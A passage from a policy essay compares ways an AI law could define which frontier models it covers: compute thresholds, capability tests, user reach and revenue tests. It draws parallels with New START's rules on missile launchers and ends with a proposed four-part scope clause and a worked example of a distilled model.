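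Compute does well by these standards because a developer can estimate it before training and others can audit it afterwards. Epoch AI adds that it is comparable across companies. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* reports that the Commission defended its use of compute in the 2025 guidelines while admitting that compute is an imperfect proxy and that the approach may change.

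**Capability tests** measure something closer to the danger than compute thresholds do. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had extra training in reasoning and more time for each answer. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1-high scored 77 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. A compute threshold would hardly register this difference, which a test would show clearly.

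A test's result depends on how much inference the testers allow and which tools they provide, so a developer could miss an ability that a determined user later brings out. Tests also come too late to help a company decide whether to prepare, so they are more useful for deciding how strictly to regulate a finished model.

**Comparison with the leading models** keeps a definition current automatically, but it makes a developer's legal position depend on what its rivals release. A company might plan a model that would be among the world's best, then find on release day that three competitors had overtaken it. It cannot check beforehand because competitors keep their unreleased models secret. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That would give companies a published standard,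 though its usefulness would depend on how often the centre revised it.

**The number of users** is another candidate. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study in a collection published by the Commission's research arm, proposes counting the people who interact directly with a model. This measure suits harms that grow with use, such as bias, which can matter even when a model is far from the frontier, but it would miss a model that only a few people use to design a weapon.

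**Rules attached to the developer** don't require measuring models. They could cover everything a large AI company does, including its distilled models, teams of agents and internal research. A revenue threshold is also easy to check, since companies already have accountants and auditors.

But Newsom's expert group warned against general tests of company size. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small developer could build an influential model, and a revenue test could also cover large companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted this warning when they opposed SB 53's revenue test. Anthropic, which the law would cover, supported the bill and argued that smaller companies were less likely to build powerful models.

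The warning is a convincing objection to relying on revenue alone. It might be better to test how much a developer spends on AI research and computing, which would exclude a supermarket chain with a chatbot but include a well-funded start-up with no sales. The FRONTIER Act's combination of spending and revenue only partly solves this problem, because the start-up would still fail the revenue test.

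None of these measures is good at everything, so it makes sense to use them for different jobs. A company can learn early from a compute figure that it must notify the regulator. Test results can then determine whether the model needs stricter rules, and duties placed on the developer can cover work that never becomes a separate model.

### Where the comparison with missiles weakens

New START's inspectors dealt with large objects that their owners could not easily copy. An AI model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a single drive, so an inspector would learn very little from counting copies. Chips and data centres are more like missile launchers because they are expensive and hard to hide, but the same chips can train a model, run one or do scientific calculations.

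Missiles also take much longer to build than AI models, so a slow procedure that was tolerable for missiles can be useless for AI. Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year to its force in 2010, so a commission that met twice a year had time to notice a new one. The distilled student in the earlier example took 3.4 million chip-hours to train, which is about two weeks on 10,000 chips. A company could train six such models in the three months that the European Parliament and Council have to object to a new threshold.

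Unlike a treaty, an AI law doesn't need the consent of those it binds. Russia could decline to count its torpedo, refuse to meet and suspend the treaty. A company can lobby, sue or leave a market, but it has to obey the law while it does business there. AI laws can therefore use tools that New START's negotiators never had, such as letting an official designate a model over its developer's objections.

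That advantage would disappear in an agreement between countries. If governments copied New START, a joint commission could settle technical details, such as how to count operations, but changing the threshold would change the governments' substantive obligations and need an amendment. With training methods improving 2.8-fold a year, a new threshold could be out of date by the time every country had ratified it. The governments could avoid this by agreeing on a schedule of future thresholds at the start, or by letting the commission change the threshold unless a government objected within a set time. The second option is more flexible, but it gives every government a veto.

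### A clause in four parts

A scope clause can combine a general definition, a measurable trigger, a power to designate and an interim duty. The table shows one possible version for an AI law and one for a treaty like New START, with illustrative numbers.

| Part | AI law | Arms treaty |
|---|---|---|
| General definition | Any general-purpose AI model, however made, that could materially contribute to a catastrophe, including with the tools and inference its users are likely to give it | Any land-based launcher, on any vehicle or structure, intended or used to launch a ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 km |
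| Measurable trigger | Developers notify the regulator of any model above 10^24 operations, counting those that generated its training data. Above 10^25, the law presumes that the definition applies. | The launcher counts toward the limits from the day it leaves the factory, and its owner gives notice within five days. |
| Power to designate | The regulator may designate a notified model, or exempt a presumed one, within 60 days, using published tests. It may lower either figure as training becomes more efficient. | The joint commission agrees on special rules for inspection, basing and movement. |
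| Interim duty | Until the regulator decides or the 60 days run out, the developer protects the parameters, does not publish them, and reports serious incidents. | Until the commission agrees, the existing rules for truck launchers apply. |

If Russia had finished Barguzin under the treaty version, all six launchers on the first train would have counted toward the limit of 800, loaded or empty, as soon as the train left the factory. The truck rules would have applied to the railcars by default, so the dispute over whether a railcar is "self-propelled" would not have arisen. Russia would have had to base the train at a declared site and bring inspectors to a missile within five hours.

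The truck rules would not fit a missile train perfectly, since they do not specify how many cars it may have, and satellites might still confuse it with a freight train. But Russia would have nothing to gain by refusing to discuss better rules, because the default ones would stay in force. The United States could not block the train by refusing either, whereas the Russian parliament's 2011 proposal would have let one side hold up a weapon indefinitely. Default rules would not have helped when Russia stopped allowing inspections of any kind.

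Designation is weaker in the treaty because neither country would let the other designate its weapons. A nuclear torpedo would still fall outside this definition, and adding it would require both governments' consent.

Now take the student model with 100 billion parameters, whose own training took 6 × 10^24 operations. If its teacher wrote all the training text, the total is 1.4 × 10^25, and the law presumes that the definition applies. Suppose the developer uses the teacher for only 45 per cent of the text in order to stay below the line:

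6 × 10^24 + 0.45 × 8 × 10^24 = 9.6 × 10^24 operations

The presumption no longer applies, but the developer still has to notify the regulator, because the total is well above 10^24. The regulator tests the student twice, once with ordinary inference and once with 100 times as much. During those 60 days the company can sell access to the model but can't publish its parameters, since nobody could take them back. If the student proves dangerous only with the extra inference, the regulator can still designate it, because the definition includes the inference users are likely to provide.

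The 60-day limit protects the developer from a regulator that never decides, but an understaffed regulator could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through. The legislature would have to pay for enough testers to meet it. A developer could also avoid notification by training a still smaller student with 9 × 10^23 operations. The regulator would first have to learn from an incident or an outside researcher that the model was worth testing, and could designate it only after lowering the notification figure.
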